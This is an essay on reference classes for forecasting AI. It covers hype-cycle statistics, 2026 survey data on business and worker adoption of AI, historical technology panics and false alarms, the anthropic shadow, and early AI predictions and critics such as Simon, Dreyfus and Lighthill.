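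The Economist extended Mullany's work in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024). It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go all the way from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten never recover. If every technology that recovers goes on to widespread use, the two figures together imply how many fall into the trough in the first place:

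share that falls into the trough × 0.4 = 0.2, so the share is 0.5

About half of the technologies would then have no slump, either because they spread without one or because they faded first. A forecaster who is confident that AI has entered the trough should start from a 40 percent chance of recovery, since the 20 percent figure also covers technologies that never reached the trough.

These numbers are rough. The Economist doesn't say how many technologies it traced or what counted as a recovery, and reviewers of the same charts can disagree about the same technology. Mullany names cloud computing and 3D printing among the few technologies that followed the curve, but The Economist says cloud computing had "no euphoria and no bust" and lists home 3D printing among the technologies that haven't come back.

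*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), by contrast, cites research on 151 emerging technologies, most of which reportedly went through all five stages of the hype cycle. If that research took its stages from Gartner's charts, the result is partly circular, because Gartner places every technology it charts somewhere on the curve.

### Remembered and forgotten technologies

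People who believe in the hype cycle usually cite railways and the internet, which are still widely used, and mention carbon nanotubes less often. The Economist's estimates would suggest that, out of 100 technologies, 50 fall into the trough and 20 of those recover. If people remember 80 percent of the recoveries but only 10 percent of the failures, they will recall 16 recoveries and three failures, and recovery will seem to follow a slump 84 percent of the time instead of 40 percent.

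People remember ridiculed failures, such as Pets.com, as proof of hype, but forget failures that drew little attention. Technologies that succeeded without a slump are also easy to overlook, because they don't fit a story about hype. Someone who remembers only ridiculed failures and spectacular comebacks will conclude that nearly every technology goes through a boom and a crash.

Gartner's charts are better than memory in one respect, because the analysts chose the technologies before anyone knew how they would turn out. But the charts include only technologies the analysts noticed, and a technology's later disappearance from them is hard to interpret. The technology may have failed, changed its name or become part of another product. Linden and Fenn wrote in 2003 that machine learning had merged with statistical methods in the 1990s to become data mining. Anyone assessing it that year could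 have counted machine learning as a technology that never succeeded by itself. The Economist's failure rate may be too high for the same reason.

### How economists calculate an adoption lag

Datasets on adoption have the opposite fault, because they consist mostly of successes. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn assembled the best-known one, which covers more than 100 technologies in over 150 countries since 1800. They use it to estimate adoption lags, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country.

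Records rarely give the date of arrival, since statisticians tend to start counting telephones or tractors only once there are plenty to count. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn infer it from the shape of the later growth. Use of a new technology grows very quickly at first and then slows, so the rate of slowing indicates how long ago growth began. In simplified form:

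extra growth in year t = k / (t − T)

Here T is the year of arrival, k is a constant, and extra growth means growth beyond the country's long-run trend. Suppose a country's use of telephones grew 10 percent a year faster than trend in 1920 and 5 percent faster in 1930. Extra growth halved, so the time since arrival must have doubled, from 10 years to 20. The telephone therefore arrived in 1910. Alexander Graham Bell patented it in 1876, so the lag was 34 years.

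Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average lag of 45 years between invention and adoption, with shorter lags for newer technologies. Some of this speed-up may appear only because the records end too soon to include late adopters of newer technologies. If the internet dates from the early 1980s and the records end in the early 2000s, no country can show a lag much longer than 20 years.

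A technology enters the dataset only if governments or industries kept statistics on it. The data include telegrams and sailing ships, which later declined, but inventions that never caught on left few statistics. This gap can greatly distort forecasts for new technologies. Suppose one new technology in ten spreads widely, and half of those do so within 20 years. A forecaster who looks only at the successes will give a new invention a 50 percent chance of spreading widely within 20 years, when the true chance is 5 percent.

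The error is smaller in 2026 than it would have been in 2022, because many businesses already pay for AI. How far AI will spread and how much difference it will make are still uncertain.

### How many businesses and workers use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks 200,000 businesses whether they have recently used AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7 percent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent in late 2025. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used to produce goods or services. The bureau then changed it to include any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 percent.

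The change of wording raised the figure about as much as the next eleven months of growth did. Kent Applied, a healthcare data consultancy, shows in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* that the share of all businesses using AI rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the survey for September 21 to October 4, 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that the Census Bureau changed the wording again on October 19 because of an executive order. The question now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", though it still mentions the old name.

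Commentators have twice pointed to a dip in this survey as a sign of trouble, and both times growth then resumed. The Economist noted in 2024 that AI use had slipped from 5.4 to 5.1 percent. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart showing use by large companies falling from about 14 percent to 12.

Other sources give much higher figures than the Census. Benaich (2026) compares the Census results with two of them in *AI adoption in 2026*. Ramp, a financial technology company, checks the transactions of more than 85,000 US businesses for payments to AI companies. The consulting firm McKinsey asked 1,719 people in 97 countries about the organizations they work for. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*.

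*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) takes its data on workers from a survey of 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. The polling company Gallup has also published its own figures. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports some of them, and *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports others.

| Source | What counts as use | Share |
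|---|---|---|
| Census, from Kent Applied | A US business used AI in any function within two weeks | 24.6% |
| Census, from Willison | Same, for businesses with 250 or more employees | 40.7% |
| Ramp, from Benaich | A business in Ramp's data paid for AI in September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | An executive said the firm actively used AI | 69% |
| McKinsey, from Benaich | A respondent's organization regularly used AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
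| Lazer and colleagues | A US worker used AI for work at least monthly | 45% |
| Gallup, from Chalfant | A US employee used AI at least weekly | 28% |
| Gallup, from Kemp | A US employee used AI at work daily | 16% |

Company size explains much of the gap between the business figures. Most American businesses are small, and a bakery with four employees counts as much in the Census figure as a bank with 40,000. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted news summary, cites a Census working paper in which 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when firms were weighted by number of employees. In McKinsey's survey, 36 percent of respondents worked for organizations with revenue above $1 billion.

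McKinsey's question is also easy for a large organization to answer yes to. Suppose a company has ten departments, each with a 20 percent chance of using AI regularly. If the chances are independent, at least one department will use it in 89 percent of such companies:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

The real effect is weaker because departments of the same company tend to behave alike, but it still makes "nearly nine in ten" much less impressive.

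The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026. The claim appears to rest on Ramp's index, but Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of businesses. The Census figure for the same month is less than half of Ramp's.

The share of workers who use AI depends mainly on how often someone must use it to count as a user. Gallup's figure for the third quarter of 2026 is 16 percent for daily use and 53 percent for use at least a few times a year.

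### From use to profit

ZDNet Korea's *“AI로 일 빨라졌다” 80%…“AI가 이익에 기여” 37%뿐* (2026), a report on McKinsey's survey, reports that eight in ten respondents who use AI felt more productive. Only 37 percent said AI had contributed to their company's profit, the same share as a year earlier. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives said AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

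Workers may be keeping the benefit for themselves. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found in a representative survey of Korean workers that AI saved its users 3.8 percent of their working time, but they mostly used it to work less intensely instead of producing more. Little of that benefit would appear in their employers' accounts. The savings are also very uneven. Lazer and colleagues found that 9 percent of American workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, and that this group accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

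The 37 percent figure is imperfect because few respondents could know what their company would have earned without AI, and because the share could stay flat while the gains at successful companies grew. It is still the closest of these measures to what investors care about, and it shows that a count of users can't replace a forecast of profits.

These figures also fit the hype cycle poorly. Linden and Fenn say the plateau begins when about 30 percent of a technology's intended users have adopted it. If the intended users are all American businesses and adoption continues at its recent pace, AI will reach that level in the first half of 2027, less than three years after Gartner placed it past the peak. Use has kept growing since that placement. But the cycle's vertical axis shows expectations rather than use, so a believer could still point to the fall in AI shares in late 2026 as the trough.

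### Is AI spreading unusually fast?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people and institutions set the pace at which a technology changes the economy, even if the technology improves quickly. In one of their main examples, factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that although 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, this use took up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

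The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, calls the speed of AI adoption unprecedented. It says that 40 percent of American employees used AI at work, up from 20 percent two years earlier. It also says that AI reached a level of adoption in two years that took the internet about five, and that the personal computer took two decades to reach most American homes. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* also finds that AI has spread much faster in Korea than the internet did.

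The comparison with computers favors AI, because IBM's first personal computer cost more than $1,500 in 1981, whereas anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. Anthropic's report gives existing devices and ease of use as reasons for AI's speed. It also compares household ownership of computers with employees' use of AI, though owning a machine and using a service are different commitments. Search engines and social media would be fairer comparisons, since people could use them on equipment they already had. The internet is a somewhat better match than the computer, but the choice of starting date still affects the result.

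*Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) avoids having to choose a starting date by comparing generative AI and the internet at points when similar shares of people used them. This is a sensible way to study who adopts a technology, but it can't show how quickly they do. The paper cites figures showing that 49 percent of people with a high level of education in the European Union used generative AI in 2025, compared with 22.3 percent of those with a low level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes even wider gaps between countries, with use ranging from over half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to under a tenth in many poorer economies. Fast average adoption in a country can therefore hide large groups that have barely started using the technology.

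Narayanan and Kapoor's comparisons have problems as well. Electricity is a single, slow case, and adopting it required wiring and new buildings, which an office worker with a laptop doesn't need to use AI. Hours of use are also a poor measure of a technology that saves time. A lawyer who uses AI to finish a day's research in ten minutes spends few hours using it. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' study used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week, but we can't tell from that alone whether AI mattered to their work.

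If business use of AI keeps following an S-curve at the pace of the past year, it will reach half of American businesses around the end of 2028. If it grows linearly instead, it will get there about a year later. Either would be fast for a business technology, though many of those businesses might be using AI only lightly.

There is strong evidence that AI has gained users quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about economic effects, and the early figures favor them. *The state of AI in 2026*, the report on McKinsey's survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40 percent of respondents at large organizations were scaling up AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22 percent. The share of all respondents reporting any contribution to profit also stayed the same, at about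 37 percent. If companies need time to reorganize around agents, the profits should come later, as they did with electricity. If the share reporting profits is still near 37 percent after several more years of growing use, slow institutions will be a less convincing explanation, and forecasters will have to consider that the gains are small or that customers and workers are keeping them.

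## Technology panics and failed warnings as evidence about AI risk

People have raised alarms about writing, novels, radio and television, and many of those alarms now look silly. Some writers conclude that alarm about AI is probably silly too. One of them, writing for the biotechnology website Genetic Literacy Project, claims that "the tech apocalypse never arrives." Grady, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, argues that exaggerated and misleading concerns about generative AI have produced a familiar "tech panic." He advises policymakers to pause new laws aimed at the technology until the hysteria has passed.

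This argument takes the outside view that a new alarm is probably false because most past alarms were. The Genetic Literacy Project writer supports it with an anecdote instead of a count of past alarms. In 2000 *Wired* published a gloomy article called "Why The Future Doesn't Need Us," and eight years later it ran a calmer sequel. But the first article was about dangers that its author expected to take decades to develop, so their absence after eight years was weak evidence against it.

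### Orben's cycle

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) defines a technology panic as a time when the general population worries intensely about a technology. Her first example is Mary Preston, a pediatrician who studied hundreds of children and concluded in 1941 that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Preston compared their habit to chronic alcoholism. Orben suggests that many parents today would be delighted if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio play.

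In Orben's account, the public first starts to worry about a new technology, often because it arrived at the same time as another troubling change. Politicians take up the worry but leave scientists to find the answer. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology. Before they have learned enough to guide policy, people begin worrying about something newer.

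ITIF's podcast *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020) introduces her work with a line about generations of "fear mongers." ITIF is affiliated with the think tank that published Grady's essay. But Orben complains in her paper that slow research delays the policies needed to make technologies benefit society, whereas Grady wants policymakers to wait.

Her cycle also doesn't show that the fears were false. People may stop worrying about radio because they have started worrying about television, even if no one has settled whether radio did harm. Fears about television did go beyond the evidence. A large study published in 1961 found that television did not make children more aggressive, but a US task force still named television violence as a major contributor to violent behavior. In 1989 an editorial in *Pediatrics* warned professionals not to play down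 television's importance merely because the research lacked straightforward statistical support.

Orben chose her examples to illustrate a pattern, and most of them concern how children spend their free time. They are a reasonable reference class for the claim that chatbots will make teenagers lonely, but much weaker evidence about whether AI could help someone build a weapon.

### The Martian broadcast

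On October 30, 1938, CBS radio broadcast Orson Welles's version of *The War of the Worlds*, in which realistic news flashes described a Martian invasion. The panic that supposedly followed is a favorite example of how easily a new medium can frighten people. In Slate (2013), the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argue that the play fooled almost nobody and that newspapers created the legend. Radio had taken much of their advertising during the Depression, and the story helped them persuade advertisers and regulators that radio couldn't be trusted with news. Ben Gross, the radio editor of the New York *Daily News*, later recalled riding through deserted streets as the play was ending, hours before his newspaper put the panic on its front page.

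The audience figures mostly support Pooley and Socolow. The C. E. Hooper ratings service telephoned 5,000 households that night and found 2 percent listening to the play, none of whom called it a news broadcast. Reporters at the *Long Island Daily Press* called 50 people. According to the Star Tribune's *'War of the Worlds'*, four were listening and none was upset. Researchers later asked six New York hospitals, and none had a record of a case specifically caused by the broadcast.

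If 2 percent of a country of 130 million was listening, the audience was 2.6 million people. Hooper reached only about 100 listening households. Even if none of them believed the broadcast, the true share of believers could have been as high as 3 percent, or nearly 80,000 people. The survey also missed homes without telephones and anyone who tuned in after being called. These numbers rule out nationwide terror, but many listeners could still have been frightened.

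In *When Historians Traffic in Fake News*, Pooley and Socolow (2018) estimate that fewer than 50 people panicked enough to flee outside. They drew on work by the historian A. Brad Schwartz, who told Michigan Public (2015) that "the hysteria existed but it was smaller than people tend to think." Both statements can be true, since most frightened people would have stayed indoors. The count would also miss anyone who ran into the street and told nobody.

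The best-known figure, about a million frightened listeners, comes from *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), by the psychologist Hadley Cantril. He relied on a poll taken six weeks after the broadcast, by which time respondents had read about the panic. The poll's estimate of the audience was more than twice as large as any other. Pooley and Socolow also object that he treated people who were "frightened," "disturbed" or "excited" as if they had panicked.

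Pooley and Socolow (2013), in *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars*, used the Rockefeller Foundation's archives to reconstruct how the book came about. The radio research project behind it had overspent, published little and needed the foundation to renew its grant. Within a month of the broadcast, the project had secured $3,000 in emergency money for what the staff called the "Mass Hysteria Study." Herta Herzog, who did much of the early work, interviewed listeners who had been frightened. Her interviews could help explain why people believed the play, but they couldn't show how many did.

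Cantril's book was more careful than its reputation suggests. One of its main findings was that some listeners checked the story against other evidence. In an interview for Big Think's *Halloween's Media Myth*, the media scholar W. Joseph Campbell points out that Cantril's own figures imply most listeners weren't frightened.

Rivalry with radio is a less certain explanation for the newspaper coverage. Skeptic Ink's *Terror from the Skies* (2013) argues that the fight between newspapers and radio was mostly over by 1938, and suggests that editors simply liked a great story. Newspapers in Chicago and Salt Lake City reported no detectable panic in their own cities. CBS also benefited from the legend, because advertisers are attracted to a network with that much power over its audience, and in 1957 it broadcast a drama about the panic. A forecaster therefore can't assume that radio would have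 corrected the newspapers' exaggeration.

Fewer listeners panicked than was reported, but the episode still contains a different technology panic. Newspapers warned that radio was a dangerous way to deliver news, and they exaggerated the evidence.

### What the Luddites wrote

"Luddite" now means someone who fears technology. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines, mostly in 1811 and 1812. Much of what historians know about them comes from letters that magistrates, army officers and paid informers sent to the government. Magistrates wanted troops, and informers earned money by having something to report, so both had a reason to describe an armed conspiracy. The government's files also contain threatening letters from the machine breakers, which the recipients had forwarded to London.

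The workers' letters describe narrower grievances. In January 1812 a declaration from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest" claimed that a royal charter let knitters destroy frames that made goods "in a fraudulent and deceitful manner." The knitters worked on frames themselves, and the basic machine was more than 200 years old. They objected to employers who used it to make shoddy stockings and drive down pay. In Yorkshire, the men who finished woolen cloth did oppose labor-saving machines, but one of their letters demanded that Parliament put down machinery "hurtful to commonality," not machinery in general.

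The letters warrant as much caution as the spies' reports. The Yorkshire letter claimed 2,782 sworn men in Huddersfield alone, and a person making a threat has reason to exaggerate his numbers. Historians have disagreed about the spies' reports. J. L. and Barbara Hammond (1919), in *The Skilled Labourer*, largely dismissed the spies' reports of a planned uprising as inventions. E. P. Thompson (1963), in *The Making of the English Working Class*, thought the spies had exaggerated a conspiracy that was partly real.

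Whether the Luddites were wrong depends on what they were warning about. Machines didn't cause permanent mass unemployment in Britain. But Thompson cites figures from 1817 in which 1,170 of 3,378 Yorkshire cloth finishers had no work and 1,445 had only some. The slump after the Napoleonic Wars probably explains part of this, but the finishers were also losing work to machines, as they had feared. A forecaster who records the Luddites as a false alarm about national employment should also record them, separately, as a sound warning about particular trades.

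### The Millerites' robes

The followers of William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher from New York State, expected Christ to return on October 22, 1844. In the popular story, they put on white "ascension robes" and waited on hills and rooftops for him to take them up to heaven. Clara Endicott Sears included such stories in *Days of Delusion* (1924), for which she had asked newspaper readers to send in memories. Eighty years had passed by then, and many of the replies repeated what parents or grandparents had said.

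For *The Midnight Cry* (1944), Francis D. Nichol searched for evidence from the time and found no reliable eyewitness account of the robes. Nichol was a Seventh-day Adventist, and his church grew out of Miller's movement, so he was a sympathetic source. However, one credible letter or diary entry from 1844 would refute his finding.

The Millerites look less ridiculous without the story about their robes, but their prediction was just as wrong. In this case, mockery distorted accounts of the believers without changing the count of failed warnings.

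### When the saucers didn't come

A critic who compares people worried about AI to a doomsday cult may also expect them to become more fervent if a predicted date passes without disaster. That expectation comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers secretly joined a group led by Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin said aliens had told her that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue believers. The book claims that the group made little effort to win converts until the prophecy failed, and then eagerly sought them.

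*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) compares *When Prophecy Fails* with newly unsealed notes from Festinger's papers and with UFO magazines of the time. The group had been seeking converts for months. According to the book, nobody published an August letter announcing the prophecy, but Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*. The book also interprets similar events differently depending on their date. In early December, Martin spent more than an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell cemetery lots, and the book treats this as part of a quiet period. On December 18, she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book presents this as vigorous recruiting.

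The researchers also influenced what they were studying. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry." When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and left the house, then returned and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and began writing a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their paid observers made up a third of the group.

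The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Her followers later published 24 books of her teachings, and Kelly found no defense of the prophecy in any of them.

Kelly goes too far in concluding that every major claim in the book is false. Members defended the new message to reporters for several days. Charles Laughead, one of Martin's chief followers, later suggested that perhaps "our spirits" had been lifted, which is the kind of reinterpretation the book predicted. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' belief in UFOs deepened after the failure. Kelly answers in his paper that believing in UFOs isn't the same as believing in the failed prophecy. He has strong evidence that faith in the prophecy didn't last, but much weaker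 evidence against a short period of rationalizing.

An earlier article, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2023), argues that survivorship bias affects the whole literature on failed prophecy, since scholars can more easily study a group that still exists. One influential review cited five groups as examples of survival. Kelly reports that two fell apart immediately, one lost many members and the fate of another can't be verified, which leaves one clear example. Kelly also finds that the most common outcome in the published case studies is the end of the group. Groups that based their prophecies on scripture did better than those that relied on a leader's revelations, which may help explain why Miller's movement left a church behind and Martin's group didn't.

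How believers behave after a prediction fails is poor evidence about whether a different prediction is true. Martin would have been just as wrong about the flood if all her followers had gone home the day before.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Famous episodes can't supply a base rate, even after historians correct the accounts of them. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner (2013) checked a longer list of 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation of a health or environmental risk. They found the cases by searching publications and websites and interviewing experts, including people from industry and think tanks.

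Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence," meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk didn't exist. They looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at national reviews, and then at journal articles. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

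| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | About a third | Acid rain, which harmed some mountain forests in the eastern United States |
| Evidence still unsettled | About a third | Brain cancer from long-term use of mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | Part of the remaining 25 or so | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | Same | Nuclear power, where they ignored radioactive waste |
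| The remedy could create another risk | Same | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of corn |

The definition excludes some alarms that most people would call false. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Large studies found no link, and ten of its researchers withdrew their support for the 1998 findings, but vaccination rates in Britain had already fallen. Hansen and Tickner don't count this baseless panic because no regulator restricted the vaccine.

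The share of false alarms among the settled cases could be anywhere from 12 to 50 percent, depending on how many of the 25 or so cases in the table's three middle groups were false alarms in the ordinary sense. If none were, there would be four false alarms and about 29 real risks. If all were, there would be about as many false alarms as real risks.

Neither figure is the false-alarm rate for warnings in general, because the list includes only warnings that critics had already called false, and most of them came from four publications. About a third of the warnings these critics dismissed were sound. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited scientists and media experts to defend products linked to hazards, and suggest that such campaigns may partly explain why so many of the alleged false alarms were sound warnings.

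They also say that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but their count can't show that. They take their missed warnings from the two volumes of the European Environment Agency's own series, whose editors chose the cases. The first volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), covers radiation, asbestos, CFCs and eleven other "well-known hazards." In every case, people had failed to heed a warning. The editors did ask industry for examples of unnecessary precaution and found none suitable, but a list of well-known hazards will always make warnings look reliable, just as a list of media panics will make them look unreliable.

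A false alarm can also have been a sensible warning. In early 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the deadly pandemic of 1918, and one of them died. Officials believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. The US government set aside $135 million for vaccine. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion, so if vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, the spending was worthwhile at any chance of a pandemic above about 3.5 percent:

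135 / 3,900 ≈ 0.035

If the vaccine could have prevented only half the loss, the threshold would have been about 7 percent. The calculation leaves out harm from the program itself, which led to some deaths. One adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Other officials thought distributing the stored vaccine would take too long. With hindsight, though, storing it would have made the false alarm much less harmful.

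### Warnings that prevent the harm

In the late 1970s, scientists found that nitrites, which protect cured meat from the bacteria that cause botulism, could form cancer-causing chemicals called nitrosamines. American regulators decided against a ban, but in 1978 they ordered producers to use less nitrite and add a compound that blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, almost no bacon had confirmable levels of nitrosamines. Two decades later, critics listed the episode among the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times."

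Successes like this one can make false alarms look much more common than they are. If 40 of 100 warnings are sound and people act on 30 of those in time, harm follows only ten. Anyone who counts disasters will conclude that 90 percent of the warnings were false, when the true share was 60 percent. The error grows as people get better at responding, and if they averted every danger, every warning would look false.

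People whose predictions fail can abuse this argument by claiming that their warnings prevented the harm. A forecaster can test the claim by looking for a measurable step between the danger and the harm, or for people whom the precautions didn't reach. The warning about bacon passes the first test because the nitrosamines were measurable and then nearly disappeared, although this doesn't show how many cancers the change prevented. The swine flu program fails the second test because it vaccinated only 40 million of 200 million Americans, and no widespread outbreak occurred among the rest.

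The same tests could apply to a warning about an AI model. If a developer fixes the model before release in response to a warning, records of its behavior before and after the fix would be better evidence than the lack of a disaster.

### Disasters that leave no historians

No past technology has wiped out humanity, but if one had, nobody could have recorded it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) works out how this affects estimates of the risk from natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions.

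Suppose a type of catastrophe struck 100 of 1,000 Earth-like planets and killed everyone on 90 of them. Historians would survive on 910 planets, only ten of which would have the catastrophe in their past. Those historians would estimate its frequency at about 1 percent, when the true figure is 10 percent.

In general, let P be the chance of the catastrophe and Q the chance that observers survive it. Then:

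apparent frequency = P·Q / (1 − P + P·Q)

This is the selection formula for biased records, where Q is the recording ratio. As Q approaches zero, so does the apparent frequency, whatever the true risk. People could write that "the tech apocalypse never arrives" in any world where writers had survived.

The correction is small for most disasters. Radio dramas, nitrites and stock market crashes leave plenty of witnesses, so the usual historical methods work. Some natural risks also leave evidence that doesn't depend on human survival. For example, scientists can count craters on the Moon to check how often large objects strike. An AI catastrophe has no comparable record.

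Philosophers disagree about whether people should also treat their own existence as evidence. If observers are more likely to exist where the risk is low, being alive is a reason to think the risk is low, and this can cancel the correction. If existence doesn't count as evidence, the absence of a past extinction is almost no evidence either way. Under both views, a clean record is no reason to think that AI is dangerous.

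## AI's own record of hype and disappointment

Forecasters who want a closer comparison than railways or radio plays can use the history of AI. In the familiar version, the field's founders promised thinking machines within a few years, failed to build them, and lost their funding in an "AI winter" in the 1970s. Companies then rushed to buy a new kind of AI program in the 1980s, and a second winter followed. A forecaster who uses this story as a base rate will expect the current boom to end the same way.

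Critics did much to shape the story of AI's hype and disappointment, but they didn't invent it. AI researchers made some of the boldest predictions and coined the phrase "AI winter."

### The predictions of 1957

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made four predictions for the next ten years in a speech at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the speech with his colleague Allen Newell, and it appeared as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

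| Prediction | Outcome by November 1967 |
|---|---|
| A digital computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | False. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | False, though AI systems now do this |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Hard to judge, because the prediction doesn't say which critics or how many |
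| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | False, though computer models did influence psychology |

Simon also said, without giving a date, that in a "visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

Richard Bellman, a fellow mathematical researcher, soon called Simon and Newell's predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. The two men replied in *Letter to the Editor* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

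In 1960 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do." Muehlhauser (2016) traces many early predictions to their original sources in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* and argues that people exaggerate this one. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment.

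This defense is weak because comparative advantage determines who does which job even when machines can do all of them, just as a lawyer who types faster than her assistant may still leave the typing to him. Simon expected people to keep working, but that doesn't limit what he thought machines would be able to do. The historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) quotes another passage from 1960, in which Simon predicted that machines would be able to take over every human function in an organization in "much less than 25 years."

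### What Dreyfus collected

The best-known collector of these predictions was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. The RAND Corporation, a research organization set up to support the US Air Force, recruited him through his brother to evaluate its AI program, led by Newell and Simon (Brey 2001). The encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* reports that RAND's Paul Armer thought he was hiring an impartial critic and delayed publishing Dreyfus's scathing evaluation.

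Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, quoted the four predictions and compared them with progress so far. Newell and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Dreyfus added other failures:

- In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved geometry theorems, expected machines to be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963.
- In 1957 Edwin Reifler expected a device within about two years that would read a whole page at a glance.
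- In 1959 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a critic of machine translation, cited estimates of five years for a reliable and versatile print reader. Five years passed without one.

Dreyfus took Reifler's prediction from Bar-Hillel, who also collected failed predictions, so the two critics count as one source for it. Dreyfus's paper also describes some early successes, including a checkers program that beat a former Connecticut champion. But Dreyfus did not try to count how many researchers had made cautious predictions or none.

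In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the AI researcher Seymour Papert accused Dreyfus of trimming quotations. Papert points out that Dreyfus quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener's claim that chess machines could make the textbook replies into the middle game, but left out Wiener's next sentence, which warned that when the machines went wrong they would "go very wrong and commit absurdities."

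Dreyfus also accused Newell and Simon of hiding their chess program's failures, citing a 1962 article by Simon. Papert replied that the article tested rules for human players, not a computer program. Four months after that article, Newell and Simon published a frank account of how badly chess programs played, which Dreyfus quotes elsewhere in his paper. A program beat Dreyfus at chess while his paper was in press.

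These corrections seriously weaken the charge that Newell and Simon hid their failures, but they don't make the predictions any more accurate. Papert accepted that Simon had made the chess prediction and that many people had said silly things about AI. He also wrote with open contempt, so he was as hostile a source on Dreyfus as Dreyfus was on AI. Half a century later, Muehlhauser found that the criticism of 1960s methods in Dreyfus's paper was largely correct. He also found that AI researchers mostly ignored the paper, and often misrepresented it when they replied.

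### What Lighthill was asked to do

Dreyfus expanded his paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972. That year the applied mathematician James Lighthill finished a survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science. The council had been receiving more and more applications for AI research, and its chairman wanted an independent view from outside the field. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies from other scientists.

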